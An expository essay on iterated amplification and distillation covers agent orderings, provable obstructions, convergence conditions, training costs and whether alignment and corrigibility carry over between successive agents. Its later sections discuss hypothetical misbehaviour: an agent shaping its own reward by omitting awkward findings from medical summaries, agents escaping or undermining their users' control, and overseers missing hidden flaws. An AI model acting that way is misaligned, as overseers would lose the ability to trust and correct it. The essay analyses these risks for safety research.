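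Comparing agents by their average score allows gains in some situations to offset a disastrous loss in another. Suppose a base agent scores 0.9 in each of ten equally likely situations, and its successor scores 1.0 in nine of them and 0.1 in the tenth. The successor's mean is (9 × 1.0 + 0.1) / 10 = 0.91, so it counts as an improvement on average. It does not count as an improvement under Christiano's order, because it is far worse in one situation. If a user is trying to switch the agent off in that situation, most people would prefer the base agent.

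The result is also sensitive to the probability of the bad situation. If that probability is p, the successor's mean is 1 − 0.9p, which is higher than 0.9 only when p is below one ninth. At 10 percent the successor is slightly better, with a mean of 0.91, but at 20 percent its mean drops to 0.82.

Real updates to language models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for "negative flips", questions that an older model answers correctly and its replacement gets wrong. They examined five updates within model families, each of which raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, the older model solved between 43 and 125, depending on the update, and the newer model failed 10 to 17 of these.

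In one example, a teacher has five classes on each weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay $15 each. The old model gave the correct total of $7,425. The new one answered $2,925, which counts only five classes from Monday to Friday instead of 25. Each model answered each question only once, so some of the flips may be due to chance rather than lost ability. But under the every-situation order, a single real loss means the new model is not at least as good as the old one.

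In principle, developers could keep both versions and use whichever is better for each question. This combination would be at least as good as either version, but it requires knowing which one to trust on each question. Sheng and Lu used signals such as the new model's confidence to pick out the riskiest 10 percent of questions, and sent those back to the old model. In one case this raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In others, it lost about as many correct answers from the new model as it recovered from the old one, or more.

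An average also depends on the choice of weights. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber reported in *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* that the company Artificial Analysis revised its index of model performance twice in about a week in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 points to 61 before the revisions and by 57 to 55 after the first. The second revision left them tied at 53. The changes in the tests were enough to erase Fable's lead, but Fable was still stronger at knowledge work and scientific computing, and Astra at workflow automation and software work in a terminal.

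Leike and Hutter show that, in their setting, any policy a computer could follow, even "do nothing", can score very close to the maximum if the weights are chosen to favor it. They give nearly all the weight to an environment that punishes any departure from that policy. No sensible person would choose such weights, but the theorem shows that averaging alone doesn't provide an objective ranking, because the ranking depends on the choice of weights.

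It can be reasonable to tolerate some losses. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a mathematical treatment of an idealized learning agent, uses the every-environment comparison but adds that a significant gain in many environments may be worth a small loss in a few others. By that standard, forgetting a fact about animals would be acceptable, but a fall from 0.9 to 0.1 would not. The obvious compromise is to use the average for ordinary work and allow no loss in a short list of situations where a failure would be hard to undo. But developers would have to write that list, and statistical guarantees of improvement usually apply to the average.

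A fixed tolerance allows small losses to add up. Suppose a successor counts as "at least as good" if it is never more than 0.01 worse than its base agent in any situation. In a chain of ten successors that each pass this test, the last could be 0.1 worse than the original agent. Christiano's order doesn't have this problem, because it is transitive: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

### An obstruction that no amount of work removes

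Christiano gives one provable obstruction. In his example, a person's brain encodes a function f that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every string of bits at random, as if by coin toss. The only way to learn the value for a string is to read it to her, one bit per second, and wait for her reply. The amplification procedure lasts N seconds.

Let Low be the set of all policies that a programmer could implement with a table of f's values on strings of up to N bits. The proof that Low is an obstruction has three steps.

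1. During the procedure, the person hears at most N bits. A computer with the table could therefore give all of her answers for her.
2. The agent A that helps her is in Low, so the same table is enough to run as many copies of A as she wants. Everything in the amplified system A⁺ can then be computed from the table, and A⁺ is in Low as well.
3. The table gives no information about strings of N + 1 bits, because each value of f is independent of the others. On such a string, A⁺ can only guess, and it will be right half the time.

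With N = 3, the table has 15 entries, counting the empty string. There are 16 strings of four bits, and the chance of guessing all their values correctly is 1 in 65,536. After a thousand rounds of amplification, the agent still has only the original 15 entries. With one more second, the person could reach the four-bit strings, but the five-bit strings would then be the next obstruction. With Christiano's one-day limit, N is 86,400.

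Adding more people doesn't help either. Two people could each listen to half of a long string, but knowing the value of f for each half wouldn't help them find its value for the whole. By contrast, if a function returns 1 when a string contains an odd number of 1s, each person can report whether her half contains an odd or even number of them, and a third person can combine the reports. Amplification fails on f because f has no structure that lets people divide up the work.

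The choice of order matters here too. An agent that knows f for a single string of N + 1 bits and is useless at everything else belongs to High. If that string might come up, A⁺ isn't at least as good as this agent in every situation, but on average A⁺ would easily beat it. The obstruction would not show up under an averaged order unless the long strings were weighted heavily.

Whether this matters depends on what f encodes. If f is just random bits, nothing is lost, because other random bits would work equally well. Christiano considers a more serious case, in which f contains information about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions. An agent that knows f may then outcompete every agent the procedure can produce. The procedure would fail the global definition's requirements on cost and performance, even if all its agents were safe.

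The function could also encode what the person values. People may need much longer than a day of reflection to work that out, so perhaps no agent built from one-day conversations can know it. Christiano thinks this is tolerable, because an agent with little grasp of human values can still understand that people want to avoid terrible outcomes, stay in control of the agents they build, and keep pace with competitors. It could protect its users' position now and learn the details of their values later. He concedes that such an agent would lack a nuanced idea of what counts as terrible, so it would have to be especially cautious or risk doing terrible things in the short term. The argument is more convincing for an agent with time to ask questions than for one that must act quickly to keep up with a rival.

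### Endless amplification

Christiano also looks for obstructions by asking what happens if amplification never stops. Amplifying the trivial policy ∅ gives ∅⁺, which is the person H working with her ordinary tools. Amplifying again gives ∅⁺⁺, in which H can call on ∅⁺. Since ∅⁺ is itself a simple arrangement of H's work, so is ∅⁺⁺, and so is every later policy in the series. Each is easy to describe using only H, although the amount of work grows exponentially.

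Under some simple assumptions, the series converges to a fixed point that Christiano calls Ω, where Ω⁺ = Ω. Ω is very similar to HCH. It has a short description, but no computer could run it. Christiano's test is to look for something that Ω can't do, because if no arrangement of copies of H can complete a task, then no amplification procedure built from H will reach an agent that can.

His hardest example is the general relativity textbook, which the one-day workers may have to write without any of them understanding the theory. Formally, High would contain the agents that can write the book, and the question is whether Ω can match any of those agents.

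This case differs from the random function because nobody has proved the task impossible, and general relativity has a great deal of structure. Christiano cites mathematical proof as a technique that connects a hard problem to a long series of simple steps, and a worker can check one step without following the whole argument. His most powerful amplification scheme also gives workers a large shared memory and lets them pass each other pointers to anything stored in it and run programs on its contents. A team with these tools could keep track of far more mathematics than any member could hold in mind.

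It is less clear how the team would judge an explanation. A worker can check that a line of algebra follows from the previous one by looking at just those two lines, but judging whether a paragraph will give a student the right idea about curved space seems to require someone who has the idea. Christiano thought that concepts slightly too complicated for any one worker were the most interesting obstruction to study, and suggested studying them with groups of people before involving machines. Qu's models give some reason for caution, since being able to do all the parts wasn't enough for them to do the whole.

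### When the worse agent is the better starting point

Chris Leong, another commenter on Christiano's essay, objected that A ≽ B doesn't imply A⁺ ≽ B⁺, because a worse policy may become the better one after amplification. This objection affects the whole framework.

An agent can score at least as well as another in every situation and still be less useful as a helper. Suppose agent B knows half of the facts that people ask about and says "I don't know" to everything else. Agent A knows the same facts and guesses the rest, correctly one time in five, so it is right 60 percent of the time. If the score counts only correct answers, A is at least as good as B in every situation. But when a person needs ten facts to solve a larger problem, and A's answers are independent, all ten will be right only about 0.6 percent of the time, and she can't tell which are wrong. With B, she knows what is missing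 and can look for another route. Penalizing confident mistakes in the score would remove this case, but developers would still need to anticipate every other feature that makes an agent useful as a helper.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that the problem is real. It studied coding agents that produce new agents by rewriting their own code. Two existing methods choose which agents to develop further largely by their benchmark scores. The paper compared each method's estimate for an agent with the best score that any of the agent's descendants achieved, and found correlations between 0.27 and 0.44. An estimate based on all of the agent's descendants, except the branch containing the best one, did better, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.78. The advantage in the final agents' performance was smaller. On 60 tasks, choosing by lineage produced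 an agent that solved 34, against 32 and 30 for the older methods, though it took less than half the computing time of the runner-up.

The same mismatch appears in language-model training. Developers often train a model to imitate worked solutions, then use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found that in one set of models the score after the imitation stage explained only 43 percent of the variation in the final score. Training on the same examples eight times rather than twice gave a better score after imitation but a visibly worse one after reinforcement learning. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, with one small model, the imitation method with the best early score had the lowest score after reinforcement learning.

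None of these experiments put a person in charge of many copies of an agent, so they don't measure amplification directly. Better agents tend to have better successors, but the correlations are too weak for developers to assume that the best current agent is always the best one to build on.

Suppose, for example, that agents have whole-number scores from 0 to 10, and that amplification adds 2 points to any agent that scores below 6 and nothing to the rest. If developers start from 0 and always train the best possible successor, they get agents that score 2, 4 and 6, and then can't improve further. But an agent that scores 5 is also reachable, because amplifying the agent that scores 4 gives 6, which is better than 5. Amplifying the agent that scores 5 then gives 7. So 7 is reachable by Christiano's definition, but only if developers deliberately train a worse agent than they could have.

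In a real project, developers would have no obvious way to know which worse agent to train. Reachability is therefore a weaker guarantee than it seems, because a chain of agents may exist that no sensible procedure would follow.

Leong's objection also weakens the test based on Ω. In the example, repeated amplification stops at 6, so Ω scores 6 although 7 is reachable. To infer that whatever Ω can't do is unreachable, Christiano must assume that amplification is *monotone*, meaning that a better input never gives a worse output. Then any agent that is no better than Ω in any situation stays that way when amplified, since Ω⁺ = Ω, so no chain from ∅ can produce an agent that is better than Ω in any situation. Obstructions don't need this assumption. An obstruction covers every agent in Low, including those that developers might weaken on purpose, so a proof like the one about the random function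 still holds even when a claim that some agent is reachable has lost most of its practical value.

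## What must amplification and distillation each guarantee?

Even if a chain of ever better agents exists, developers need a procedure that will follow it. In March 2017 Christiano sketched an argument that repeated amplification and distillation would do so. The argument is about *model-free reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions work, without building a model of the world to plan with. It makes two claims:

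1. Every agent in the sequence is benign.
2. The last agent matches the state of the art, meaning the best that the learning algorithm can achieve.

Christiano had not formalized either claim and wasn't sure anyone could do so completely. He still thought there was a very good chance, perhaps as high as 50 percent, that the basic strategy would eventually work for this kind of agent. He gave the reasoning in a few paragraphs of prose, so the notation and detailed steps below are a reconstruction.

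### Claim 1: every agent is benign

Distillation uses a slow, benign overseer to train a fast, benign agent. Christiano splits this into two problems. *Reward learning* turns the overseer's judgment into a reward function for training the agent. *Robustness* means that the agent stays benign in situations unlike those in its training, even if it is incompetent there. For example, a translation program may translate an unfamiliar dialect badly, but it must not start working against its user. So distillation has to guarantee safety everywhere, but competence only in familiar situations. Christiano thought that getting enough robustness was the largest technical uncertainty in the plan.

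Amplification takes a fast, benign agent and returns a slow, benign system. In Christiano's example, a person works for an hour and consults the agent thousands of times. The combined system may pursue something that neither the person nor the agent wanted. Suppose a hospital manager with two well-meaning helpers asks for shorter waiting times. The first helper turns this into "reduce the number of names on the waiting list", and the second, which sees only that instruction, suggests deleting names.

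In the notation of the per-round definition, where S is the set of agents with the safety property, the two guarantees are:

if the overseer is in S, the agent it trains is in S;

if A is in S, then Amplify(H, A) is in S.

If both hold and the first overseer is a benign human, claim 1 follows by induction. The human trains a benign agent, the human and that agent together form a benign overseer, and that overseer trains the next agent. Critics doubt that a benign overseer can always detect what training has put into its successor, and Christiano himself warned that a small chance of failure might grow exponentially over the rounds.

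### Three conditions for claim 2

Distillation alone would produce weaker and weaker agents, since each would be less capable than its overseer. Claim 2 therefore depends on how much amplification adds. Write a for the capability of an agent, Amp(a) for the capability of the person working with many copies of it, and r for the best that the learning algorithm can achieve. Christiano's argument needs three conditions:

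- **Crossing:** for every level ℓ except the highest possible one, some agent below ℓ amplifies to a level above ℓ.
- **Monotonicity:** if a ≥ b, then Amp(a) ≥ Amp(b).
- **Infimum:** distillation returns an agent whose capability is at least inf(Amp(a), r).

The *infimum* of two levels is the highest level that is no higher than either of them. On a single scale, it is the smaller number. If the algorithm can reach level 6, the new agent must reach at least level 6 when the overseer is at level 8, and at least level 4 when the overseer is at level 4. The agent should be able to do any task that the overseer can do and the algorithm can learn. This condition must hold even when developers train for robustness, which might otherwise make the agent less capable.

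No agent is below the lowest level, so crossing that level requires instead that amplifying the weakest possible agent produce a better one.

### The proof on a single scale

Suppose first that capability lies on a single scale, so that any two agents can be ranked. Let a₀, a₁, a₂, … be the capabilities of the successive agents, and let s be their *supremum*, the lowest level that none of them exceeds. For example, the supremum of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, … is 1, though no number in the list equals 1.

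Claim 2 requires s to be at least r. Suppose instead that s is lower than r.

1. Then s is not the highest possible level, since r is higher. By the crossing condition, some agent b below s has Amp(b) > s.
2. Since s is the lowest level that no agent in the sequence exceeds, and b is lower still, some agent in the sequence must exceed b. Call it aₙ.
3. By monotonicity, Amp(aₙ) ≥ Amp(b) > s.
4. By the infimum condition, the next agent is at least as capable as the smaller of Amp(aₙ) and r. Both are greater than s, so the next agent exceeds s.

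This contradicts the definition of s, so s is at least r. The same argument with r in place of s shows that some agent reaches r after finitely many rounds.

That last result fails if r is the highest possible level, because the crossing condition doesn't apply there. The gains could then keep halving, so that the agents approach r but never reach it. Christiano avoids this case by assuming that the learning algorithm falls short of the highest possible capability.

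The crossing condition must also start from an agent *below* the level. Suppose amplification halves the distance to 6 for every agent below 6, and takes an agent at exactly 6 up to 8. Then an agent that can get past 6 exists, but the sequence 0, 3, 4.5, 5.25, … never produces it.

### A ladder of eleven levels

A toy example with levels 0 to 10 shows how the two steps interact. The table gives the agent's level after each round in three cases.

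| Case | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification adds 2, distillation loses 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Amplification adds 2, distillation loses 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| As in the first case, but amplification cannot get past 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the first case, the agent gains one level per round until it reaches 9. Amplification then takes it to 10, the top of the ladder, and distillation brings it back to 9. In the second case, amplification works just as well, but each successor is worse than its base agent. Developers who looked only at the amplified systems would see a clear improvement over the current agent in every round, even as the agents got worse.

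In the third case, amplification adds nothing at level 6. If it is also monotone, meaning that a worse agent never gives a better result, then no agent at level 6 or below ever gets past 6. This is an obstruction as defined in Christiano's essay on capability amplification. The agent stops at 5, because amplification takes it to 6 and distillation takes it back to 5. Even with perfect distillation, it would stop at 6.

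The first case makes steady progress even though it violates the infimum condition. An overseer at level 4 trains an agent that reaches only level 3, although the algorithm could learn more. So the condition is stricter than necessary, and amplification only has to gain more than distillation loses. Some loss may be useful, because IDA depends on the overseer being more capable than the agent it is training. With perfect distillation, the overseer would have to judge an agent as capable as itself.

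### Can amplification cross every level?

Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* makes an assumption close to the crossing condition. It supposes that a person above some threshold of general ability could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, given similarly intelligent assistants and unlimited memory and time, and that at least some human experts are above this threshold. As support, Cotra mentioned only that Ought, a non-profit organization, was gathering evidence. Even if the assumption is true, the crossing condition could fail, because a real amplification step has a time limit.

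OpenAI makes two more modest assumptions: a person can divide any piece of a task into smaller parts, and can do very small instances of the task unaided. For example, someone defending a computer network could consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. At the smallest scale, a person would judge whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

This leaves open whether the divisions ever lead from the whole task to such small pieces. *Progress and preservation in IDA*, a post on LessWrong, requires that when a person divides a question, no part is harder than the original and at least one is easier. Finding the division and combining the answers must each also be easier than answering the original question. These conditions still don't guarantee that the person saves time. If a question takes ten hours to answer directly, but dividing it, answering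 the parts and combining the results take four hours each, the person loses two hours.

Repeated division must also end in questions that a person can answer, which may never happen if each division simplifies the parts by less than the one before. The post adds that each division must preserve the question's meaning, and that slight changes at each step could add up to a large one.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Consistency*, describe a present-day process with a similar ceiling. A language model solves a mathematics problem, then solves it again with its previous solution in view, and repeats this several times. No person takes part. Let f be the chance that a new attempt corrects a wrong answer, and b the chance that it spoils a right one. If both stay constant, another attempt raises accuracy, acc, only when

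f · (1 − acc) > b · acc,

and accuracy approaches f / (f + b).

Suppose f is 20 percent and b is 5 percent. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right will, on average, correct 8 of its 40 wrong answers and spoil 3 of its 60 right ones, so its score rises to 65. At 80 right answers, it corrects 4 and spoils 4, so further attempts don't raise its average score, and 80 percent is like level 6 on the ladder for this kind of amplification.

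Wu and colleagues also train the model to do better on its first attempt, using its own later solutions as a guide. They prove, under idealized assumptions, that after n updates the first attempt is as good as the original model's attempt n + 1. This training would bring the first attempt closer to the 80 percent limit but would not raise the limit. To exceed it, the model would have to correct wrong answers more often relative to how often it spoils right ones.

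In experiments on five mathematics competitions, the largest model averaged 60.1 percent on its first attempt and 66.3 percent with repeated attempts. After training on the questions without being given the answers, it scored 64.2 percent on its first attempt, keeping about two thirds of the gain from repeated attempts. Repeated attempts by the trained model then reached 72.2 percent. This is the ladder's first pattern, in which amplification gains more than distillation loses. It doesn't establish that training raised the best score the model could reach, because the original model might also have reached 72 percent with many more attempts.

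### The gap when agents have several skills

Christiano thought of the possible capabilities as a *complete lattice*, rather than a single scale, in which two typical agents are incomparable. *Domain Theory*, a 1994 handbook chapter by Samson Abramsky and Achim Jung, defines a complete lattice as a partial order in which every subset has a supremum and an infimum. If each agent is described by scores on two skills, the supremum of two agents takes the higher score on each skill and the infimum takes the lower. For example, the infimum of (8, 4) and (6, 6) is (6, 4).

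In a lattice, step 2 of the proof fails. On a single scale, an agent in the sequence that isn't at or below b must be above b, but with several skills the two may simply be incomparable. Suppose the agents are

A[n] = (1 − 1/n, 1 − 1/n),

so that the first three are (0, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (2/3, 2/3). Their supremum is (1, 1). Let the learning algorithm be able to reach (2, 2), so there is plenty of room to improve. The crossing condition promises that some agent below (1, 1) amplifies to something above it. But that agent might be (0, 1), which has none of the first skill. No A[n] is ever at least as good as (0, 1), because its second score is always less than 1. Monotonicity then tells us nothing about what A[n] can do when amplified, and the step that should carry the sequence past (1, 1) may never start.

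A defender of the argument could reply that the crossing condition also applies at (1, 0) and (0, 1). At (1, 0), it requires some agent (x, 0), with x less than 1, to amplify to a first score of at least 1. The sequence eventually overtakes that agent, so a later successor gets a first score of 1. The same reasoning at (0, 1) gives a second score of 1, and the sequence can then continue. This reply rescues the example only if amplification works even for agents that have one skill and none of the other, and it isn't available for other lattices.

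Even with two skills, gains can disappear during distillation. Let scores run from 0 to 10, fractions included, and suppose the learning algorithm can reach (6, 6). Amplification follows two rules:

- If an agent's first score is at most 3 and its second score, y, is below 8, it amplifies to (3, y + 2).
- Every other agent amplifies to (10, 10).

This amplification is monotone and crosses every level. If we start from (0, 0) and distillation returns exactly the infimum, the next agents are (3, 2), (3, 4) and (3, 6). Amplifying (3, 6) gives (3, 8), which is an improvement, but the algorithm can't learn the second skill beyond 6, so the next agent is (3, 6) again. The procedure meets all three of Christiano's conditions and still gets stuck halfway to its target in the first skill, so Claim 2 doesn't follow from those conditions.

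### Repairing the argument

*Domain Theory* defines a notion of approximation that can be applied to sequences of agents. An agent b *approximates* a level s if every steadily improving sequence whose supremum is at least s eventually produces an agent at least as good as b. For example, (0.9, 0.9) approximates (1, 1), but (0, 1) does not, because the sequence A[n] is a counterexample.

A stronger crossing condition closes both gaps. For every combination of abilities s that falls short of r in at least one skill, there must be an agent b such that

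b approximates s, and

inf(Amp(b), r) is better than s in at least one skill.

The first line ensures that the sequence eventually produces an agent at least as good as b. By monotonicity, that agent amplifies to at least Amp(b). The second line ensures that some of the gain remains after distillation, so the next agent is better than s in some skill and s can't be the supremum. The argument also assumes that each successor is at least as good as its base agent, as the third line of the per-round definition requires. For the sequence to reach r in finitely many rounds, rather than just approach it, some agent that approximates r must amplify to at least r.

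A simpler and even stronger assumption is that every round adds at least a fixed amount c to each skill still below r, or brings it up to r. If r is (6, 6) and c is 0.5, twelve rounds are enough to reach r from (0, 0). Gains of this size can't continue forever on a scale with a fixed top. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proves that if quality runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.4, later gains can't total more than 0.6, so each round's gain must eventually shrink. The assumption can therefore hold only until the agent reaches r.

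Either assumption is hard for amplification to satisfy. If the algorithm has already learned all the mathematics it can and the helpers' judgment of people has stopped improving, further gains in the helpers' mathematics don't satisfy either assumption. Developers would need evidence that amplification can improve the lagging skill and that a fast agent can learn the improvement.

### How much the procedure costs

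A procedure that eventually matches the state of the art could still cost too much to compete. Christiano's estimate of the extra training cost is

total overhead = slowdown + (overseer calls per agent call) × (relative cost of the overseer).

The slowdown comes from reward learning and robustness, which may require developers to run the agent more times during training. Christiano said that he would be happy with values such as

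10% + 0.01% × 1000 = 20%.

In this example, training that runs the agent a million times calls the overseer 100 times. Each call uses as much computation as 1,000 runs of the agent, so the overseer adds the equivalent of 100,000 runs, a slowdown of 10 percent.

The result depends heavily on how often training needs the overseer. Consulting the same overseer once every hundred runs would add 1,000 percent to the cost. If the agent takes a second, the overseer takes a day and cost is proportional to time, then training could consult the overseer only once every 864,000 runs to keep the added cost at 10 percent.

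The formula leaves out the cost of training a whole sequence of agents. Ten equally expensive agents would cost ten times as much as one. But earlier agents are less capable and may be cheaper to train. If each takes 20 percent as long as the next, all the earlier agents together add

0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 0.25,

or 25 percent of the cost of the last one. If every agent also has the 20 percent overhead, the total is 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5 times the cost of training the final agent without any safety measures. Developers might save more by starting each agent from its predecessor's parameters.

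Christiano thought it plausible, but far from certain, that the overhead would meet his stricter condition and shrink toward zero as learning algorithms improve. One reason for hope is that learning to defer to human control may not get proportionally harder as the agent's other work gets harder. Another is that time spent on reward learning and robustness may also make the agent more capable. Cotra left open how many resources training would take.

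### A single agent that helps define its own reward

In another version, a single agent, A, learns continually instead of being replaced by a sequence of new agents. The person consults the current A to decide what reward to give it. Christiano thought this was more likely to be efficient and closer to how developers train AI, but it adds a risk because A can influence the standard used to train it.

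Suppose A writes summaries of medical studies, and the person also asks A whether each summary is accurate. A tends slightly to leave out awkward findings and to approve summaries that do the same. The person trusts A's advice and gives those summaries high rewards, so training strengthens the tendency. Honest summaries then get lower rewards, because A has learned to prefer summaries that omit awkward findings. Once this pattern takes hold, it is stable, because A manipulates the reward function in a way that rewards further manipulation.

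With separate agents, A[n] stays fixed while it helps the person judge A[n+1]. A[n+1] therefore can't change A[n]'s standards during training, though it might learn to exploit weaknesses in A[n]. AlphaZero didn't need separate agents because the rules of Go determined who won, regardless of the network's predictions.

Christiano suggests two remedies. The person could sometimes judge A's work without A's help, or could consult an older version of A, as developers sometimes do to stabilize programs that learn by playing against themselves. He notes that both bring back part of the original sequence of agents, though perhaps with less overhead.

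Neither remedy addresses a problem he considered even more serious, which arises if safe reward learning depends on slowing the learner down. With separate agents, developers can limit how much more capable each one is than the last. It is much less clear how they could limit the progress of a single agent that never stops learning, so that agent may become more capable than its overseer before anyone notices.

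## Does safety carry over from each agent to the next?

The argument that every agent in the sequence is benign is an induction with two premises, that people can trust the first agent and that each trustworthy agent helps to produce another. In September 2018, Armstrong described a disagreement with Christiano about whether the second premise makes sense. In a simplified picture of the scheme, a human checks A[0], and each agent A[n] then checks that A[n+1] is still aligned. Armstrong's objection was the one from *ALBA*, that an agent may behave well only because it lacks the power or the ideas to do harm.

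Armstrong had made the point more exactly a few months earlier in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018). Let T[n] be the tasks that A[n] works on and P[n] the set of policies it can choose from, which is a rough measure of its power. Armstrong agrees that some process could probably guarantee this:

if A[n] is aligned on T[n] using P[n], then A[n+1] is aligned on T[n] using P[n].

But developers want A[n+1] to take on harder tasks, and it will have more options. They therefore need a different guarantee:

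if A[n] is aligned on T[n] using P[n], then A[n+1] is aligned on T[n+1] using P[n+1].

A spam filter is aligned as long as it can't influence which messages people send. An agent that moves boxes may be safe only while it can't plan more than 16 moves ahead. Testing either one on its current job, however carefully, won't show what it will do once it no longer has that limit.

A reader of the September post gave an example of a flaw that is present from the start but does no harm for the first several rounds. Suppose an AI is misaligned only in how much energy it uses, and each round multiplies that amount by ten. If the first agent uses one watt, the agent after ten rounds uses 10 gigawatts, about as much as ten large power stations produce, which is a problem for people. After nineteen rounds, it would need 10 billion gigawatts, more than fifty times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

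### Judging successors as part of the property

Christiano answered that he meant something stronger by alignment. In his sense, an aligned agent takes no unaligned actions and also judges more capable agents in a way that preserves alignment, including their tendency to preserve it in later agents.

In notation that neither of them used, let S* be the largest set of agents such that every member

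takes no unaligned actions, and

produces, together with the human, a successor that is also in S*.

With S* as the safety property, the second line of the per-round definition is automatically true, because any agent in S* has a successor in S*. That leaves all the difficulty in the first line, since showing that A[0] is in S* requires knowing how A[0] will judge A[1], how the resulting A[1] will judge A[2], and so on to the end of the sequence. Armstrong accepted that the induction preserves this property but found it far less intuitive than ordinary good behavior. For example, the one-watt agent isn't in S*, because its later successors are catastrophic, but a test of its current behavior wouldn't show this.

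Armstrong expected any proposed concept of alignment to meet one of four fates:

1. It doesn't pass from one agent to the next.
2. It already contains everything that people value, so the induction works but contributes nothing.
3. It passes on, but it is too narrow to make a powerful agent good.
4. It passes on and the result is good, but only one or two rounds were really needed.

He thought the first three were more likely. When a reader asked what the fourth would look like, he described people who know what they want an AI to do except for a few specific unsolved problems. They might build a few levels of more intelligent agents, under tight constraints, just to solve those problems.

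The same reader replied that the list is convincing if each agent maximizes some simple measure of value, since that measure is either right or wrong from the start. But the early agents needn't work like that. An agent could want to help people, realize it doesn't know how, and therefore ask questions and defer to the answers. It might go through many useful rounds of this before it learned what people value. This seems to be a valid objection to the list, though it shows only that a fifth outcome is conceivable.

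Another reader doubted that A[n] would be capable enough to assess A[n+1] at all. Developers could narrow the gap in capability between the two by taking smaller steps, but they would then need more steps, and each one adds another chance of failure.

### Why corrigibility might correct itself

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Alex Zhu wrote and Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, concedes that alignment alone would probably become distorted. If a well-meaning assistant delegates to another, which delegates to another, and so on, the hundredth may have a very strange idea of what the user wanted. Christiano hopes the induction will preserve corrigibility, which the FAQ describes as alignment plus extreme caution about whether one is aligned and cautious enough. A corrigible agent asks its user when it isn't sure what they would approve of.

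Christiano has two intuitions about why corrigibility would last. One is that corrigibility has a simple core, which people could teach an AI more easily than all their values. The other is that a somewhat corrigible agent wants to become more corrigible, since its user would want that. He therefore compares corrigibility to a broad basin in which an agent that starts anywhere moves toward the middle.

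If that is right, the induction doesn't need exact copying. Suppose each round removes half of the flaws an agent inherits, while training adds ten new ones. The number of flaws then settles at about 20, whether the first agent had 5 or 500. But this works only for flaws that the agents are willing and able to remove, which excludes flaws that make an agent hide them or stop wanting correction.

One critic pointed out that training can't push agents toward the middle of the basin, because nobody has a perfect measure of corrigibility to train on. Corrigibility depends largely on the motive behind an action, which is hard to observe. The push therefore has to come from the agents themselves, and the critic thought the case for this rested on a made-up story about an agent with humanlike motives. According to Zhu's FAQ, Christiano considers a better understanding of corrigibility one of the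 most important research directions, and would be far more pessimistic about the whole plan if corrigibility turned out not to be robust.

### Two guarantees and the gap between them

Christiano asks for two guarantees about each agent. The performance guarantee is that the agent does well on average on the tasks it typically gets. The control guarantee is that no input leads the agent to do *incorrigible optimization*, which means working to escape or undermine its user's control. The control guarantee is stricter because people can correct a few bad answers, but the effects of a single successful attempt to disable the means of correction may be permanent.

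A critic in the discussion of the FAQ combined the two in a formula. If o is an observation, p(o) its probability and π(o) what the agent does in response, then the developers are trying to maximize

Σ p(o) · f(o, π(o)) − max c(o, π(o)).

The function f measures performance and c measures how catastrophic an action is. The second term is the largest value of c over all observations, however unlikely. Suppose an agent averages 0.9 for performance and does something with a catastrophe score of 10 on one input in a million. Subtracting the maximum catastrophe score gives the agent −9.1, whereas subtracting the average would lower its score by only 0.00001.

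The critic doubted that these two terms capture what people want, because the formula values each decision separately, while a decision's value can depend on other decisions. For example, a second wrong character does no further damage to a program that the first has already crashed, and copies of an agent that need to meet can choose any place, as long as they all choose the same one. Christiano replied that the overseer could score each decision by the difference it makes, and that being predictable enough for copies to meet is a separate skill, like being good at chess.

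A more serious problem is that the induction may fail even with both guarantees. Suppose A satisfies both and amplification preserves them. If distillation then produces a new agent with a rare, harmful flaw, the amplified system, as overseer, has to notice it. The performance guarantee doesn't ensure that it will, because an overseer can be good on average and still miss an obscure flaw. The control guarantee doesn't ensure it either, because it only rules out misbehavior by the overseer.

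The person who pointed this out suggested a third guarantee, that the overseer can detect any violation of the control guarantee in any later agent, and any violation of the third guarantee itself. This guarantee is very close to S*, and it would be just as hard to establish for the first agent.

Christiano thought that an average-case guarantee about the overseer, the amplified system, could provide something close to a worst-case guarantee about the new agent. The overseer would search for an input that makes the agent misbehave, and one success would be enough to expose a flaw. If the search fails 10 percent of the time, then 10 percent of the tests fail, which doesn't mean that the agent misbehaves on 10 percent of inputs. Developers can then repeat the search. Ten independent searches, each with a 90 percent chance of finding an existing flaw, would all miss it only once in 10 billion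 times.

The calculation assumes independence. The critic imagined an overseer that finds the flaws in every possible agent except the one it has to check. Repeating the search wouldn't help this overseer, since it would fail every time for the same reason. Christiano answered that about half of the overseer's training tasks would be to check the *current* agent, so an overseer that kept failing at this would perform poorly on average.

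That answer works as long as someone can tell that the search failed. When a search finds nothing, either there was nothing to find or the overseer missed it. Christiano planned to score a random sample of A's work by calling the amplified system again, so a flaw that the whole amplified system can't recognize would never lower the score. He wrote that if amplification couldn't certify agents as benign, "then we are just screwed anyway," and said that the checking task has to be set up so that it isn't too hard.

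### What a regret bound can promise

The agent under inspection keeps changing during training, so an average over a fixed set of tasks isn't quite what Christiano needs. He turned to *online learning*, the study of algorithms that meet tasks one after another and learn as they go. Its guarantees concern *regret*:

regret = (total loss of A) − (total loss of the best model in a comparison class).

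Loss is a penalty for mistakes, and the comparison class is a set of models that A could have learned to match. A regret bound limits how far A can fall behind the best of them, on any sequence of tasks, even one that an adversary chose. Many such bounds grow in proportion to

√(K · log N · T),

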